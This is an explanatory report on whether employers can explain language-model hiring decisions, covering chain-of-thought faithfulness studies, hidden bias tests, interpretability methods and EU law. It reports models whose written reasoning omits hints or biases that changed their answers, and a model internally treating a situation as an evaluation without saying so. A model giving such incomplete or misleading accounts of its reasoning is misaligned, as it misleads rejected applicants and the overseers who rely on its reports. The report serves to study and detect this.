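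Young repeated the test on twelve openly available reasoning models. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledging one were broader, and the model may have changed between the two studies. A second way of judging the same texts raised the overall figure to 83 per cent. Advertising a model as "75 per cent faithful" without describing the test would therefore be misleading.

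The reasoning also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. It acknowledged 79 per cent of influential hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 54 per cent of those from a professor, and 36 per cent of those that presented the answer as the model's own earlier choice. In recruitment, a manager's note that she "thinks highly of" one candidate resembles the professor's opinion more than the stolen key.

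By a rough keyword count, the hints appeared in the working about 88 per cent of the time and in the final answers about 29 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer will leave out most of the working anyway. Either way, the rejected applicant would normally receive only the final text, so an employer that expects to explain its decisions should keep the working too.

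*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account may describe some steps correctly but omit something that influenced them. Such an account might satisfy an engineer who wants to follow the steps, but the applicant has a stronger interest in completeness, because the missing influence could be her best ground for contesting the decision.

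### Hidden factors in hiring

Planted hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. Reasoning models did better than others but still had the problem. In the research closest to the employer's case, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven models decide which software engineers to interview, using 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. A program produced two versions of a CV that differed in one respect, such as a man's or a woman's name, and compared the decisions.

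Suppose an employer does this with 1,000 CVs. Sixty get an interview only with the woman's name and twenty only with the man's, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the name made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance as (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, a value that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a factor only if it passed this kind of test and the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the responses where the decision had flipped. They used a stricter threshold for the test because they tested many factors.

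Five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In a separate test on loans, adding one sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 change its decision. Both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as a decisive problem and the other treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A reader who saw only one explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

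Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an uncited factor may be a legitimate one, and that other differences between the CVs could affect the direction of a bias. Their method also finds only factors that a person or another language model has proposed for testing. But an employer can use it without access to the model's internal workings, and it does not rely on the model's account of itself.

### Looking inside the model

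Another approach, *mechanistic interpretability*, examines the computation itself to try to work out how a network turns its inputs into outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

When a language model processes a CV, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for *features*, patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a woman's name. They also look for *circuits*, the connections through which features affect one another and the output. They check whether a feature matters by changing it and seeing whether the output changes.

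Elhage and colleagues began by studying models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96. They identified "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copy what followed it. Induction heads helped explain how these small models pick up patterns from a prompt.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applied the approach to hiring. Once prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between racial or gender groups, and the written reasoning gave no sign of it. The researchers found directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and removed the differences along them. In simplified form, the edit is

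h′ = h − (h · u − c) u

Here h is the list of activations, u is the direction for gender, with length 1, and c is a fixed neutral value. The product h · u measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. If h · u is 3 for a woman's name and −1 for a man's, and c is 1, the edit changes both values to 1. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 per cent and always fell below 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the internal representations of race and gender had been affecting the decisions, but it does not fully explain why the model rejected any one applicant.

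A newer technique translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as an evaluation, although its output did not mention this. Descriptions can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation, which would be useful to know about a hiring model. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require faithful descriptions. The descriptions are also post-hoc explanations, and the researchers used separate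 methods to check them.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Developers need to investigate actual misbehaviour, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

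Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are readable even in very large models, and that earlier researchers misinterpreted evidence as showing that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, complete explanations may become easier to produce. For now, though, an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its activations.

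### Who owes the explanation

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, developers of these models must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

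Neither article obliges the developer to explain a particular output to the person it affects. The rejected applicant has to ask the employer for an explanation, under Article 86 if a recruiter used the ranking to make the decision, or under the GDPR if the decision was in effect automated. The employer may depend on a software company for information, and that company depends on the model's developer. Both companies can learn from the documentation how the model performed in tests, but not why it ranked this applicant 41st.

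An employer that uses a general chatbot instead of specialised software could take on more duties than it expects. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the system's provider. Once the postponed rules apply, the employer would have to document and test the system as its provider and also give the explanation required of a deployer.

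### Can the employer explain what the model "actually applied"?

If the GDPR applies, the employer can't safely forward the model's own reason as an account of the procedure "actually applied", because it doesn't know whether the reason is true. But it can test the reason. The model wrote that the applicant had no experience of leading a team, so the employer can add such experience to her CV and run the ranking again. If she stays in 41st place, the reason was wrong, or at least incomplete. If she rises to 8th, the employer can truthfully tell her that this experience would have made a difference.

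To do this months later, the employer needs the same version of the model, the original instructions and the other applicants' CVs, since her rank depends on theirs. The developer may have withdrawn the model by then. The employer should also repeat each run, because the same prompt can produce different rankings.

Even a successful test doesn't rule out other influences, because the employer could vary the applicant's name, university and employment gap but could never try every possible change to her CV. Its best argument would be that the CJEU thought a counterfactual might be sufficient in CK's case. But according to the draft Dutch guidance, organisations that use large neural networks are unlikely to meet the duty to explain, and the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse. No judgment has settled the question for language models, but an employer that lets one rank applicants freely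 is taking a considerable legal risk.

Article 86 is easier to satisfy if the recruiter formed her own view of the CV, because she can then give her reasons for the decision and describe the ranking's role separately. If she only copied the model's sentence into the rejection letter, she has no reasons of her own to add.

### Using the model only to extract facts

The employer could avoid much of this difficulty by using the model to read the CVs and a published rule to make the decision. Young's survey of the research describes a related method from Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code is then run to get the answer. The code is a faithful account of the solution because running it produced the answer, although the translation can still contain mistakes.

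Suppose the employer's rule gives 3 points for each year of relevant experience, up to five years, 8 points for a driving licence and 6 for having led a team. Anyone with 20 points gets an interview. The model reads the applicant's CV and fills in a form:

| Fact | Model's entry | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 2 years | 6 |
| Driving licence | Yes | 8 |
| Has led a team | No | 0 |
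| **Total** | | **14** |

Her CV says that she "coordinated four colleagues" on a project. If that counts as leading a team, she has 20 points and should get an interview. She can see which entry is wrong and point to the line that contradicts it without knowing how the model reads text. The employer could make this easier by having the model quote the passage behind each entry.

The model might still treat the same phrase as leadership in a man's CV but not in a woman's. This is easier to detect than bias in a free ranking, which has no correct answer to compare with. If the employer changes only the name, every entry on the form should stay the same, and any systematic difference is an error.

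The employer would also have to justify the rule, just as SCHUFA has to justify taking points from people who move house. The employer would lose some of the advantage of a language model, which can take account of an unusual career that doesn't fit a standard form. Young points out that translation into code does not work for open-ended reasoning, and much of recruitment is open-ended. An employer might add a row for "overall suitability", worth up to 20 points, and let the model fill it in. That row alone could then decide whether someone got an interview, and nobody could explain the score to the applicant.
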